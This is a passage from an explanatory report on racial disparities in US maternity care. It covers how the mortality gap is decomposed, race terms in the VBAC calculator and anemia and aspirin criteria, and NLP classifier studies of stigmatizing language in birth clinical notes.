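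The shares explained by different factors can add up to more than 100%, even when the factors do not overlap, because risks often multiply. As an invented example, suppose Black women are 1.5 times as likely as White women to have a severe complication and twice as likely to die if they have one. Their death rate is then 1.5 × 2 = 3 times as high. Equalizing the risk of complications would lower the ratio from 3 to 2 and remove half of the excess. Equalizing survival after a complication would lower it from 3 to 1.5 and remove three-quarters, so the two shares add up to 125%.

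Within a single model, the method divides the explained part of the gap among the factors, so their shares add up. But the shares depend on which factors the researchers include, and some can be negative. In Georgia, the characteristics of women's neighborhoods and counties accounted for −7.5% of the gap. This means that, with the other factors in the model held constant, Black women lived in places associated with slightly fewer complications. It does not mean that segregation protects them, because the insurance and hospital factors already include much of its possible harm.

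### Whether the unexplained part is bias

Nearly every study leaves some of the gap unexplained, and advocates and researchers often attribute that part to racism. There are good reasons to suspect unequal treatment. The gap persists among women with similar incomes, insurance and recorded illnesses, and among women in the same hospitals. The New Jersey study found a gap even among patients of the same doctor and ruled out the most obvious medical explanation. Review committees judge most of these deaths preventable, so differences in care could affect who survives.

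However, the unexplained part includes the effects of everything the researchers did not measure. Hospital codes may show that a woman has diabetes but not how severe it is or how long she has had it. If Black women with diabetes are sicker on average, a model that adjusts only for the diagnosis will leave part of the gap unexplained even if all patients receive the same care. The size of the unexplained part also depends on the model. For the same women in Georgia, it shrank from 70% to 50% of the gap when the researchers added the hospital constants.

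The unexplained part of the gap can also understate bias. If a Black woman's doctor ignored her high blood pressure for years, the model attributes her later complication to poor health. If discrimination steered her to a worse hospital, the model attributes the resulting harm to the hospital. Neither kind of unfairness appears in the unexplained part, and both can occur even when delivery room staff treat her the same as a White patient.

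For these reasons, the unexplained share of the gap may be larger or smaller than the share caused by bias. Studies like the one in New Jersey are more informative because they examine a situation in which bias and hidden illness would produce opposite results. Cesareans suit this approach because hospitals record when each one happens. Slow responses to bleeding and dismissed headaches probably matter more for maternal deaths, but they are much harder to study because they rarely appear in billing data.

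## Race as an input to obstetric risk formulas

A race correction is a term in a clinical formula that changes the result according to the patient's recorded race. The best-known example in obstetrics was in a calculator that estimated a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after cesarean (VBAC). Unequal cesarean decisions can affect the predictions of such a formula. If doctors give up on labor sooner when the patient is Black, hospitals will record fewer successful vaginal births among Black women, and a formula fitted to those records will predict a lower chance of success for them.

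A woman who has had one cesarean can usually schedule another or attempt a vaginal birth. A vaginal birth spares her an operation and makes later pregnancies safer, but if the attempt fails, she has an unplanned cesarean, which causes more complications than a planned one. The decision therefore depends partly on her chance of success.

### The 2007 formula

The obstetrician William Grobman and colleagues presented the calculator in *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (2007). They used the records of 7,660 women who had attempted a VBAC at 19 academic hospitals. The formula first adds up a woman's characteristics:

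w = 3.766 − 0.039 × age − 0.060 × body mass index + 0.888 × previous vaginal birth + 1.003 × previous VBAC − 0.632 × recurring indication − 0.671 × Black − 0.680 × Hispanic

It then converts the total into a probability:

p = e^w / (1 + e^w)

Every term after body mass index is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A recurring indication means the first cesarean took place because labor had stopped progressing, which could happen again. *Validation of the Grobman model for successful vaginal birth after cesarean section* (Rawashdeh, Aljalodi and colleagues, 2023) gives all the terms except the two for race, which come from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020).

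For a 30-year-old White woman with a body mass index of 25, no previous vaginal birth and no recurring indication, the total is 3.766 − 1.170 − 1.500 = 1.096, which gives a 75% chance of success. If the clinician records her as Black, the total falls to 0.425 and the chance to 60%. Recording her as Hispanic also gives 60%.

The term for Black women lowered the score as much as an extra 17 years of age or 11 points of body mass index. It also outweighed the term for a recurring indication, which describes a problem in the woman's own previous labor. The race terms halved the odds of success, which fell in the example from about 3 to 1 to about 1.5 to 1. Slides published by New York City incorrectly state that the terms halve the chance of success.

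Grobman and colleagues could have left race out of their formula. Vyas and colleagues point out that marital status and insurance type also predicted success among these women, but the formula included neither. Leaving them out was sensible, since few doctors would advise a woman to have surgery because she was unmarried, and the same reasoning applies to race.

"Success" in these records also depends partly on the staff. Some attempts end because the baby is in danger, others because a doctor decides labor has gone on long enough. The formula cannot distinguish a woman who could not have given birth vaginally from one whose doctor ended the attempt too early.

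### From a low score to a repeat cesarean

The calculator's developers found that women with scores below 60% who attempted a VBAC had twice the complication rate of women with similar scores who scheduled a cesarean. Some hospitals based a rule on this finding. One site in Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2024), *Automating Racism*, had a policy of offering a VBAC only to women who scored above 63%. The White woman in the example would have qualified there, but a Black woman with the same medical history would not.

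Rubashkin and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four sites in 2019 and 2020, while the race terms were still in use. Chloe, a Black patient with a score of 25%, recalled that when she asked about a VBAC, her doctor immediately said they would schedule a cesarean. The doctor listed the reasons only after further questions, and they included her weight, her age and being African American. Destiny, a Black patient with a score of 12%, had a doctor who supported her choice, and she gave birth vaginally.

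The score also depended on who filled in the race field. Beatriz, who has a Hispanic mother and a White father, scored 56% as White and 40% as Hispanic. Her doctor encouraged her to choose White because choosing Hispanic would lower her score. One clinician said her practice would probably enter a patient with any African ancestry as African American, while others entered everyone as White to avoid the correction.

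The interviews show how the calculator could restrict a woman's choices, but 31 patients are too few to establish how often it did. The paper still concludes that the calculator led to fewer attempts among women from racial minorities. The researchers also selected participants to cover a wide range of scores, so they were not a typical group.

Being refused one attempt at vaginal birth can affect a woman's later births. If the Black woman in the example had a VBAC and became pregnant again at 33, with the same body mass index, her score would rise to 90%. If she had a second cesarean instead, the formula would no longer apply to her, because Grobman and colleagues studied only women with one previous cesarean.

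Refusing a woman a vaginal birth after cesarean (VBAC) does not feed back into the formula's race term, because the formula uses data only from women who attempted one. But it would reproduce the racial gap in cesareans, which would then seem to confirm that Black women were poor candidates for VBAC.

### Why a single cutoff is hard to justify

Even an accurate score does not determine who should attempt a VBAC. Suppose the risk of a serious complication is V after a successful attempt, U after an unplanned cesarean and C after a planned one. The risk of an attempt is then p × V + (1 − p) × U, and it equals the risk of a planned cesarean when:

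p = (U − C) / (U − V)

In an invented example, the risk is 0.6% if an attempted vaginal birth succeeds, 1.6% if it fails, and 1.0% for a planned cesarean. An attempt is then safer if its chance of success is above 60%. If the risk of a planned cesarean were 1.2%, the cutoff would drop to 40%.

These risks may differ by race. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that Black and Latina women had more severe complications after a planned repeat cesarean than after a VBAC, whereas White women had similar rates after both. By itself, this would justify a lower cutoff for Black and Latina women. But Black women who had an unplanned repeat cesarean had the highest estimated risk, so encouraging an attempt at vaginal birth that is likely to fail could also do harm. The calculation also omits a woman's wishes and any plans for more children.

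### The dispute over the race terms

According to Consumer Reports, public opposition to the race terms began in 2019 with a paper that Darshali Vyas co-wrote as a Harvard medical student. The New York City slides summarize its argument. Doctors had long claimed that non-White women had narrower pelvises, and one writer in 1886 called this an "animalized arrangement" found in "lower races". The paper argued that race more often stands in for the effects of racism on income, education and access to health care.

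In their 2020 article, Vyas and colleagues also objected that lower scores could discourage doctors from offering vaginal birth to Black and Hispanic women, who already had more cesareans than White women.

The defense of the race terms is that they made the predictions more accurate. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) note in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that Black and Hispanic women succeed less often in studies of VBAC. Race probably captures differences in health, income and care that the other terms miss. A formula that ignores a real difference may give some women false hope and lead them into an unplanned cesarean.

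Coots and colleagues also criticize proposals to equalize how often doctors recommend a VBAC to each racial group. Equalizing these rates could require different cutoffs by race, so doctors might advise some women against an attempt that would have benefited them and encourage others to try when the risks outweigh the benefits. Coots and colleagues propose judging a formula by its effects on patients.

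National figures only partly support the race terms. *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025) reports that attempts at vaginal birth after cesarean succeeded for 77.2% of White women, 75.0% of Hispanic women, 71.0% of Asian women and 67.0% of Black women. By these rates, Black women's odds of success were 0.60 times those of White women, fairly close to the 0.51 in the old formula. Hispanic women's odds were 0.89 times those of White women, but the formula also used 0.51 for them. It had no term for Asian women, although they succeeded less often than Hispanic women.

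The comparison is rough because the national rates do not account for age, weight or previous births. Still, it suggests that the Hispanic term was much too large for recent patients.

Studies from other countries provide less evidence about race than critics have suggested. *Validation of a Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery Prediction Model* (Misgan, Gedefaw and colleagues, 2020) found that the formula worked about as well in Ethiopia without the race terms as it had in the United States. But the study left race out because it varied little among the patients, so it could not test whether including race improves predictions in a mixed population.

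### The 2021 replacement

In 2021 Grobman and colleagues published a new calculator without race or ethnicity, based on the same group of women. According to Medical Algorithms' *Model of Grobman et al for predicting vaginal birth after cesarean delivery*, the new calculator replaces body mass index with separate terms for height and weight, and subtracts 0.966 if the woman takes medication for chronic high blood pressure.

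Black women are more likely to have high blood pressure before pregnancy, so the new term for it will lower their scores more often. But it applies only to women who have the condition, whatever their race. The height term may also lower Hispanic women's scores somewhat, because they are shorter on average than White women.

Researchers usually summarize the accuracy of such formulas with the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen woman who succeeded had a higher score than a randomly chosen woman who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The old and new calculators both have a value of 0.75.

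The equal result means race is not needed to rank women by their chance of success, but it does not show that the new scores are well calibrated for each group. According to Coots and colleagues, the developers did not report the new calculator's accuracy by race.

Two local studies suggest that the new scores are more accurate. *Validation of a new calculator* examined 225 patients, including 83 who were Black or Hispanic. Among Black and Hispanic patients, 76% of attempts succeeded, compared with average predictions of 60% from the old calculator and 69% from the new one. The observed rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, so it differs statistically from the old prediction but not from the new one. *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* also found that the old calculator underestimated Black and Hispanic women's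 success at an urban hospital.

Both studies' results could reflect how local doctors selected patients. If doctors encouraged only their most promising patients to attempt a VBAC, the success rate would exceed the prediction even with a good formula. In Jordan, where only 21% of eligible women attempted one, Rawashdeh and colleagues found higher success rates than predicted in almost every score range. They suspected that doctors had mainly supported women with a high chance of success.

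### Changes in practice after 2021

Removing race from the calculator had no detectable effect on national practice. Hikade and colleagues compared trends before and after the change and found that neither VBAC attempts nor VBACs had become more common in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. The ratios of observed to expected rates ranged from 0.99 to 1.04, and none differed significantly from 1.

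Foley, Blee and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts*, studied 1,905 births in one health system and found that the share of women attempting a VBAC rose from 33% before the pandemic to 45% after the change. The increase was almost the same for Black women (47% to 59%) and White women (28% to 40%). White women had never lost points for race, so something other than removing race from the formula probably caused most of the increase.

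In this health system, Black women attempted a VBAC far more often than White women even while the old calculator's race terms were in use, which also complicates the claim that the calculator kept Black women from trying. The study needs some caution because one of its tables seems to have swapped the numbers of successful and unsuccessful attempts.

Nationally, VBACs were becoming more common long before the revision. *Racial, Ethnic, and Geographic Differences in Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* reports that the rate among women with a previous cesarean rose from 10.0% in 2011 to 14.7% in 2021, so the race terms were probably not a major cause of the national pattern. They could still have done serious harm in hospitals with strict cutoffs, and a national average would not show that harm.

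### A lower threshold for anemia

The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) once accepted a lower hemoglobin threshold for diagnosing anemia in Black women. Hemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. ACOG's 2008 guidance used a standard threshold of 11.0 grams per deciliter in the first and third trimesters, but repeated an older Institute of Medicine recommendation to subtract 0.8 from it for Black adults.

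A woman with a hemoglobin of 10.5 late in pregnancy would therefore count as anemic if she was White but not if she was Black. The Black woman could miss iron treatment and begin labor less able to tolerate blood loss, even though anemia is more common among Black women.

The medical argument for the adjustment was that some Black women carry alpha thalassemia, an inherited trait that slightly lowers hemoglobin and does not improve with iron. But many do not, and a blood test for ferritin, which reflects the body's iron stores, can help identify those who need iron. The lower average hemoglobin among Black women may also include untreated iron deficiency, in which case the adjustment made a health problem look normal. ACOG dropped the adjustment in 2021 and now applies the same thresholds to everyone.

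### Race as a reason to offer aspirin

Low-dose aspirin reduces the risk of preeclampsia by about 15% in women at increased risk. The US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises on preventive care, recommends aspirin for women with at least two moderate risk factors. Its 2021 list of these factors includes a first birth, obesity, age 35 or over, low income and being Black. The panel attributes the increased risk among Black women to social causes and explicitly rejects a biological explanation.

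Under the recommendation, a doctor should offer aspirin to a healthy 28-year-old Black woman who is expecting her first baby and has no other risk factor, because her race and her first pregnancy count as two factors. A White woman with the same history has only one and doesn't qualify.

Here race gives a woman access to aspirin, a cheap treatment that rarely causes serious harm in pregnancy. The criterion is still crude, because it treats a wealthy Black woman and a poor one as equally exposed to racism. Doctors may also wrongly infer from it that the difference in risk is biological. Offering aspirin to all pregnant women would avoid both problems, but many would then take a drug they did not need.

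### What makes a race term harmful or helpful

The effect of a race term depends mainly on what doctors do with the result. A higher estimated risk leads doctors to recommend aspirin to Black women, but in heart surgery, Vyas and colleagues warn, it could steer Black patients away from an operation they need. They describe a calculator that raised the estimated risk of death for one low-risk bypass patient from 0.492% to 0.586% when they changed the patient's race from White to Black.

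An unnecessary course of aspirin does little harm, but wrongly refusing a woman a VBAC means she has major surgery and faces more risk in later pregnancies. A cutoff makes wrongful refusals more likely because a few points can decide whether she has any choice.

Coots and colleagues are right that a formula should be judged by its results for patients, but this requires an outcome that does not depend on biased decisions. A race term may accurately predict when doctors will end a labor by cesarean and still mislead a woman about whether she could give birth vaginally.

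Using race in a risk formula is harder to defend when doctors can measure the relevant condition directly, as they can with iron stores or high blood pressure. No routine test measures the social causes of preeclampsia, so race is more reasonable as a criterion for offering preventive aspirin. Race is easy to remove from a short formula, but a language model may still infer it from the wording of a clinical note.

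## How notes about mothers differ by race

Stigmatizing language is wording in a clinical note that conveys a negative judgment of the patient, such as doubt, blame or the label "difficult". Two research groups have compared American maternity notes by race, and both found stigmatizing language more often in the notes of Black women than in those of White women. The gap was small in one study and about twofold in the other, partly because the groups counted different things.

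### Earlier studies outside maternity care

Research on stigmatizing language in clinical notes began in other fields. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) found only nine studies up to April 2022, none of them in maternity care.

*Testimonial Injustice* (2021) looked for signs of disbelief in 9,251 notes from an internal medicine clinic. Notes about Black patients had 1.48 times the odds of quoting the patient's own words, as in 'had a "reaction" to the medication', and 1.25 times the odds of containing a word such as "claims" or "insists".

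*Negative Patient Descriptors* (2022) searched the notes of 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical center for terms such as "refused", "agitated" and "noncompliant". Clinicians had described 11.3% of Black patients and 3.9% of White patients negatively at least once. After adjustment for other differences between patients, Black patients' odds of being described negatively were 2.54 times those of White patients.

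How much stigmatizing language a study finds depends heavily on the definition it uses. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* (2022) used lists of discouraged terms for diabetes, substance use and chronic pain, and found them in 1 in 40 hospital admission notes, more often in notes about Black patients. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a study that found such language in 43% to 59% of notes, depending on the type of note. Differences in how staff write at different hospitals are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

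### A study of 18,646 births

Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues (2025), in *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, analyzed 206,248 notes on 18,646 women who gave birth at two hospitals in the northeastern United States from 2017 to 2019. Hispanic women made up 59% of the patients, White women 23% and Black women 11%. Race was missing for 45% of the women, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. They left out American Indian and Alaska Native women because there were too few.

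The researchers took ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on general text and then on hospital notes, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to sort sentences into four stigmatizing and two positive categories. They counted a woman as having a type of language in her notes if at least one sentence fell into that category.

The table gives an example of each category and the share of women who had it. The F1 score combines a classifier's positive predictive value (P) and sensitivity (S) as 2PS ÷ (P + S), so a perfect classifier scores 1. The last column gives Black women's odds relative to White women's, adjusted for demographic and birth characteristics, with 95% confidence intervals.

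| Category | Example | F1 | Black women | White women | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalized language or identities | "Dominican unmarried unemployed female" | 0.9 | 11.9% | 5.2% | 1.26 (1.01–1.58) |
| Difficult patient | "Poor effort with pushing" | 0.8 | 33.0% | 28.5% | 1.11 (0.97–1.26) |
| Unilateral or authoritarian decisions | "instructed to never sleep in bed with infant" | 0.7 | 29.0% | 26.7% | 1.08 (0.95–1.23) |
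| Questioning patient credibility | "Unsure if patient telling the truth" | 0.6 | 0.1% | 0.1% | not estimated |
| Preferred language or respect for autonomy (positive) | "declines epidural at this time" | 0.9 | 61.4% | 54.1% | 1.23 (1.09–1.38) |
| Power or privilege (positive) | "having a strong social/emotional marriage" | 0.8 | 13.4% | 13.1% | 0.94 (0.79–1.12) |

Overall, 54.9% of Black women and 46.7% of White women had at least one stigmatizing sentence in their notes. The gap shrank as the researchers adjusted for more characteristics.

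| Adjusted for | Any stigmatizing language | Any positive language |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 (1.25–1.54) | 1.31 (1.18–1.46) |
| Age, marital status, insurance and preferred language | 1.22 (1.09–1.37) | 1.18 (1.05–1.32) |
| The same, plus previous births, type of delivery and length of pregnancy | 1.16 (1.03–1.31) | 1.20 (1.06–1.35) |

The paper's abstract reports that Black women had 22% higher odds than White women of having stigmatizing language in their notes, before adjustment for the birth itself. After that adjustment, the odds were 16% higher, as shown in the last row. If 46.7% of White women have such language in their notes, an odds ratio of 1.16 corresponds to about 50.4% of otherwise similar Black women, a gap of less than 4 percentage points. A further model also adjusted for conditions such as preeclampsia. The main text does not give that model's estimate for stigmatizing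 language, but according to the text, fewer of the model's results were significant.

Adjustment may also hide some of the bias, as in the studies of complications. The odds ratio for marginalized language fell from 2.48 to 1.25 once the researchers adjusted for marital status, insurance and the other demographic characteristics. But this category includes remarks that a woman is unmarried or unemployed, so adjusting for those characteristics removes part of the difference the category is meant to capture.

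Hispanic women's notes had about the same adjusted odds of containing stigmatizing language as White women's notes (odds ratio 0.96). Hispanic women's notes were less likely to contain signs of power or privilege, such as a partner's prestigious job (odds ratio 0.62).

### Why Black women may have more of both kinds of language

Surprisingly, Black women's notes contained more positive language as well as more stigmatizing language. Hulchafo and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may overcorrect for their own bias by writing more warmly, though they acknowledge there is no direct evidence of this in health care.

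A simpler possibility is that Black women had more notes, which would have given the classifier more chances to find a sentence of either kind. If every note has the same chance, q, of containing a stigmatizing sentence, the share of women with no such sentence in n notes is (1 − q)ⁿ. Black women would then need only about 11% more notes than White women to produce the whole adjusted gap in stigmatizing language. The same calculation for positive language gives about 13%.

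Black women have more complications, so staff plausibly write more about them, but the models did not adjust for the number of notes. The researchers did analyze short and long stays separately, and the adjusted odds ratios for stigmatizing language were similar, at 1.19 for stays under three days and 1.15 for longer ones. Both were at the edge of statistical significance. Splitting by length of stay is only a partial check, because the second group combines women who stayed three days with women who stayed for weeks.

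The data also did not include the hospital or clinician behind each note. If more Black women gave birth at the hospital where staff wrote more bluntly about everyone, part of the gap would come from a difference between hospitals.

### How the researchers built the classifier

*Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes* (Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same team trained the classifier. Four people with experience in nursing or qualitative research marked the sentences that fitted the categories in 1,771 notes from 2017, with two people reading each note. They found 963 examples, and marginalized language was the most common category.

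The readers agreed 72% of the time, but people who marked sentences at random would also agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The readers' 72% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement. The readers settled their differences by discussion, but the low kappa shows that even trained people often disagree about what is stigmatizing.

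Some categories had few examples, so the team used software to find more. The software turned each sentence into a vector and measured how closely two vectors pointed in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the directions are identical. For each of 250 known examples, the software retrieved the five most similar sentences from other notes, and the team accepted 502 of these 1,250 sentences as new examples. They then added an equal number of ordinary sentences and set aside a fifth of the whole collection for testing.

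ClinicalBERT had the best average F1 score, 0.78. A much simpler method that weighs individual words and ignores their order scored 0.76. The researchers credit ClinicalBERT with capturing context and nuance, but a gap of 0.02 is weak evidence for that.

The test probably also makes the classifier look better than it is. Half of the test sentences contained stigmatizing or positive language, but most sentences in real notes contain neither, so a smaller share of flags would be correct, as in the earlier example of rare deaths. If a classifier finds 80% of stigmatizing sentences and wrongly flags 5% of the others, 94% of its flags are correct when half of all sentences are stigmatizing, but only about 25% are correct when 1 in 50 is. The similarity search may also have put nearly identical sentences in both the training and test sets.

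The team tested the search itself in Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2026), *Semantic Similarity Search Approach to Extract Exemplars of Stigmatizing and Positive Language*. They retrieved 1,000 sentences and checked whether each belonged to the same category as the example it resembled. The categories matched for 46% of the 831 sentences with a similarity of at least 0.5, and for 69% of the 93 with a similarity of at least 0.75.

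Most of the correct matches above 0.75 were positive. Only 18 of the 32 sentences retrieved for stigmatizing categories were correct, including 2 of 7 for "difficult patient". One sentence wrongly retrieved for marginalized identities was a remark that a mother lived nearby and could visit her baby. Sentences on the same subject can have similar vectors even if only one conveys a judgment. The study did not measure how many examples the search missed.

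### Whether the sentences are stigmatizing

Some of the examples are hard to defend. One note reads "Unsure if patient telling the truth." Another records a social worker's warning that staff would contact child services if the yelling in the room continued. Either note could affect how the next doctor treats the woman.

Other examples look routine. The researchers' examples of authoritarian language include "Received patient awake and alert ambulatory in room", which means that she was conscious and walking. Their examples of "difficult patient" language include "Complained of itching on palms/soles". Many clinicians use "complained of" for any symptom, and itching on the palms and soles can be a sign of a liver disorder of pregnancy, so leaving it out of the notes could be dangerous.

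Hulchafo and colleagues reply that they studied patterns in the notes and did not try to judge each writer's intention. This is a fair defense, because a neutral detail, such as a partner's job, can still stigmatize if clinicians mention it mainly about one group. But a pattern can also arise because the facts differ. The researchers' codebook treats "late registrant", a term for a woman who starts prenatal care late, as marginalizing. Some Black mothers in the survey described earlier could not get a first appointment as early as they wanted, so the term may be accurate and still wrongly imply that the mother was to blame for the delay.

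The team also reclassified mentions of power or privilege, which it counted as stigmatizing in the 2024 paper and as positive in the 2025 study of race. Moving the category back would raise the share of women whose notes contain stigmatizing language and could change the gap between groups.

Patients could help decide which wording is offensive. In a survey that Barcelona and colleagues summarize, about 10% of 22,959 patients felt judged or offended by something in their notes. Only 2% of the respondents were Black, so the survey provides little evidence about how Black women see the wording in their records.

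The finding on credibility is the least reliable. The classifier detected doubt about the patient in the notes of 16 of the 18,646 women, although human readers had found 51 examples in only 1,771 notes. The classifier had few examples to learn from, and the test set contained only about a dozen. The count is probably low because the classifier missed most cases, not because clinicians rarely doubted these women.

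Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, used a narrower definition. They searched 13 million notes for a short list of terms such as "claims", "insists" and "poor historian" (a patient who gives an unreliable account of their symptoms). Their reviewers distinguished "he insists he has stopped drinking", which suggests doubt, from "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist", which does not. The reviewers agreed with each other far more often than the readers of the maternity notes did, scoring 0.87 on a measure similar to kappa.

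Language doubting the patient appeared in 0.82% of notes. At that rate, the 206,248 maternity notes would include about 1,700 with such language. Notes about Black patients had 1.29 times the odds of undermining the patient's credibility and 0.82 times the odds of supporting it, for example by calling the patient a "good historian". About a tenth of the notes came from obstetrics and gynecology, but the paper does not report separate results for them.

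Terms for drug seeking were an exception, as clinicians used them less often about Black patients. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid these terms because they know the stereotype. If so, less use of the most obvious words would not necessarily mean less bias.

### A second maternity study

A study in Washington, DC, also used a narrower definition and found a larger gap. *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors* (Tabaie, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) examined history, examination and triage notes on 9,302 women who gave birth at two hospitals between 2016 and early 2020. The researchers started with the 15 words from the Chicago study, such as "combative" and "hysterical", and added related words. Two experts then read 1,874 sentences to separate criticism of a patient from harmless uses of the words, and the researchers trained a classifier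 on the experts' decisions.

Of the 9,302 women, 444 (4.8%) had a negative description in their notes, about a tenth of the share in the northeastern study. Black women's odds of having one were 2.05 times those of White women, after adjustment for age, insurance and complications. Of the 444 women, 70.5% were Black, but this percentage means little by itself because the paper does not report the racial makeup of the whole group.

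In the test, 95% of the classifier's flags were correct, but it found only 61% of the negative descriptions. It had particular trouble when clinicians reported that a woman was taking her medication but added that they were not sure. So it probably undercounted doubt as well.

The Washington study is better evidence of negative portrayals, because few people would consider "combative" a routine description. But it does not show that clinicians described the same behavior differently by race. Some women are agitated because they are in pain or short of oxygen, and a note should record that. If staff ignore Black women's pain more often, more Black women may become angry, and an accurate note would then reflect poor care rather than biased wording.

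### The link with complications

The northeastern team's *Documentation of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records and Birth Outcomes* (Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stigmatizing language was associated with birth complications among 18,897 women from the same hospitals and years. Compared with women whose records contained no stigmatizing language, those whose records contained any had 1.36 times the odds of a cesarean among low-risk births, 1.68 times the odds of severe bleeding after birth and 1.23 times the odds of chorioamnionitis, an infection of the membranes and fluid around the baby. The models adjusted for race, age, insurance and several health conditions.

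The researchers propose that such language is a sign of bias, which could lead to worse care, but they warn that the study cannot establish cause and effect. It is at least as plausible that complications led to the language, because the notes came from the whole hospital stay, including the days after a complication. A woman who has a cesarean or a hemorrhage stays longer and sees more staff, who write more notes about her. The models did not adjust for length of stay or number of notes.

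Stigmatizing language appeared in the notes of 52.7% of low-risk women who had a cesarean and 44.6% of those who did not. By the calculation used earlier for race, if every note had the same chance of containing such language, 27% more notes for the women who had cesareans would produce the entire difference. Surgery and recovery could easily add that many.

Some of the flagged sentences may describe the complication itself. The 2024 paper gives "patient complaining of lightheadedness" as an example of "difficult patient" language, and lightheadedness is a common symptom of blood loss. The "difficult patient" category had the strongest association with hemorrhage (odds ratio 2.07). "Poor effort with pushing" likewise describes a slow labor, a common reason for a cesarean.

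More seriously, the claim that stigmatizing language harms other groups and protects White women probably comes from an error in the statistical model. For White women, authoritarian language was associated with much lower odds of a low-risk cesarean (odds ratio 0.36). For each other group, the model multiplies this ratio by a further term, which is 4.09 for Black women and gives 0.36 × 4.09 = 1.47. The ratios for Asian and Hispanic women are almost the same, and so is the overall ratio for all women, 1.46. The overall ratio could not be that high if White women, who made up more than a fifth of the sample, had a ratio of 0.36.

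Cesareans account for 38% of births in this paper but 26% in the study by Hulchafo and colleagues. The two cover nearly the same women, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

The Washington study was more likely to capture notes written before a complication, because it used mainly early notes and excluded any from a later readmission, though some could still have followed a complication during the delivery stay. Women who had a severe complication or were readmitted within 42 days had 1.40 times the odds of a negative description. The comparison group left out women with premature births or babies in intensive care, which makes the contrast larger than it would be among all mothers.

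A stronger test would use only notes written before the first sign of a complication and compare women with similar amounts of text in their notes. Until someone does that, the link between wording and complications is weak evidence that the wording, or the bias behind it, causes harm.

### Whether wording changes the next clinician's care

Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. In *Do Words Matter?* (2018), Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues randomly assigned medical students and residents to read either a neutral or a stigmatizing note about an invented patient with sickle cell disease. This inherited blood disorder causes episodes of severe pain and, in the United States, mostly affects Black people. According to HealthDay News (2018), 413 trainees took part, 54% of those invited.

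Trainees who read the stigmatizing note had more negative attitudes toward the patient, averaging 20.3 on the attitude score compared with 25.1 for those who read the neutral note. They also chose less aggressive treatment for the patient's pain, scoring 4.7 compared with 5.3. These figures come from the journal's 2019 correction to the original article. Because the researchers assigned the notes at random, the wording is the most likely cause of both differences.

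HCPLive's *stigmatizing language in medical records affects future treatment* reports that residents had more negative attitudes than students, whichever note they read. Mary Catherine Beach, who designed the study, suggested that trainees may pick up negative attitudes from colleagues. Black participants generally viewed the patient more positively, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Broken Records* (2018).

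The trainees did not treat real patients, and a doctor who does has more information than a note provides. The experiment also compared whole notes, so it does not show which phrases mattered. But even a single term may have an effect. *When Words Shape Care* (2026) describes an experiment in which mental health professionals were more likely to recommend punitive measures for someone described as a "substance abuser" than for someone described as having a substance use disorder.

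Neither experiment involved childbirth, and the effect of wording may depend on the stereotype it evokes. In *Negative Descriptors of Patients With Sickle Cell Disease*, Wesevich, Vangelatos and colleagues (2026) found that the odds of a negative description were 2.46 times as high for patients with sickle cell disease as for Black patients without it, but similar to the odds for patients with opioid use disorder. They concluded that the bias may have more to do with opioid use than with race. The sickle cell experiment's results may therefore apply best to mothers whom staff suspect of misusing drugs, and less well to a woman described as a late registrant.

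### How copied text persists

Templates can also automatically insert text from the admission history into later notes. Tabaie and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians type only 18% of the text in inpatient notes, with most of the rest copied or filled in by software. Much of the copied text comes from the history and physical examination, so a remark on admission has the most chances to spread. KFF Health News' *Embedded Bias* reports that labels such as "difficult" and "disruptive" can be hard for patients to escape once they are in the record.

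The two maternity studies counted each woman once for a given kind of language, however often it appeared, so copies of a remark did not inflate their results. Beach and colleagues counted notes, so a phrase that several doctors copied could count several times.

Copying can also make one opinion look like a consensus. Suppose a nurse writes "poor compliance" after a woman misses two prenatal visits because she has no transport. Other clinicians copy the phrase into the admission history, the anesthesia note and the discharge summary. When the woman goes to an emergency department with a headache a week after the birth, the doctor sees four notes that seem to agree about her, although only one person made the judgment. If the nurse later corrects the first note, the three copies won't change.

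## Errors in recorded diagnoses, tests and race fields

Developers usually take their labels from the diagnosis codes and test results in a woman's record, so mistakes there change what a model learns to predict. If clinicians miss a condition equally often in every group, the model will underestimate everyone's risk by the same proportion. If they miss it more often in Black women, the model can also rate Black women as lower risk than White women who are no more ill.

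### How unequal detection biases a label

Suppose a share p of the women in a group have a condition. Clinicians record it for a share s of the women who have it, which is the record's sensitivity, and wrongly record it for a share f of those who do not, which is its false-positive rate. Then:

recorded rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

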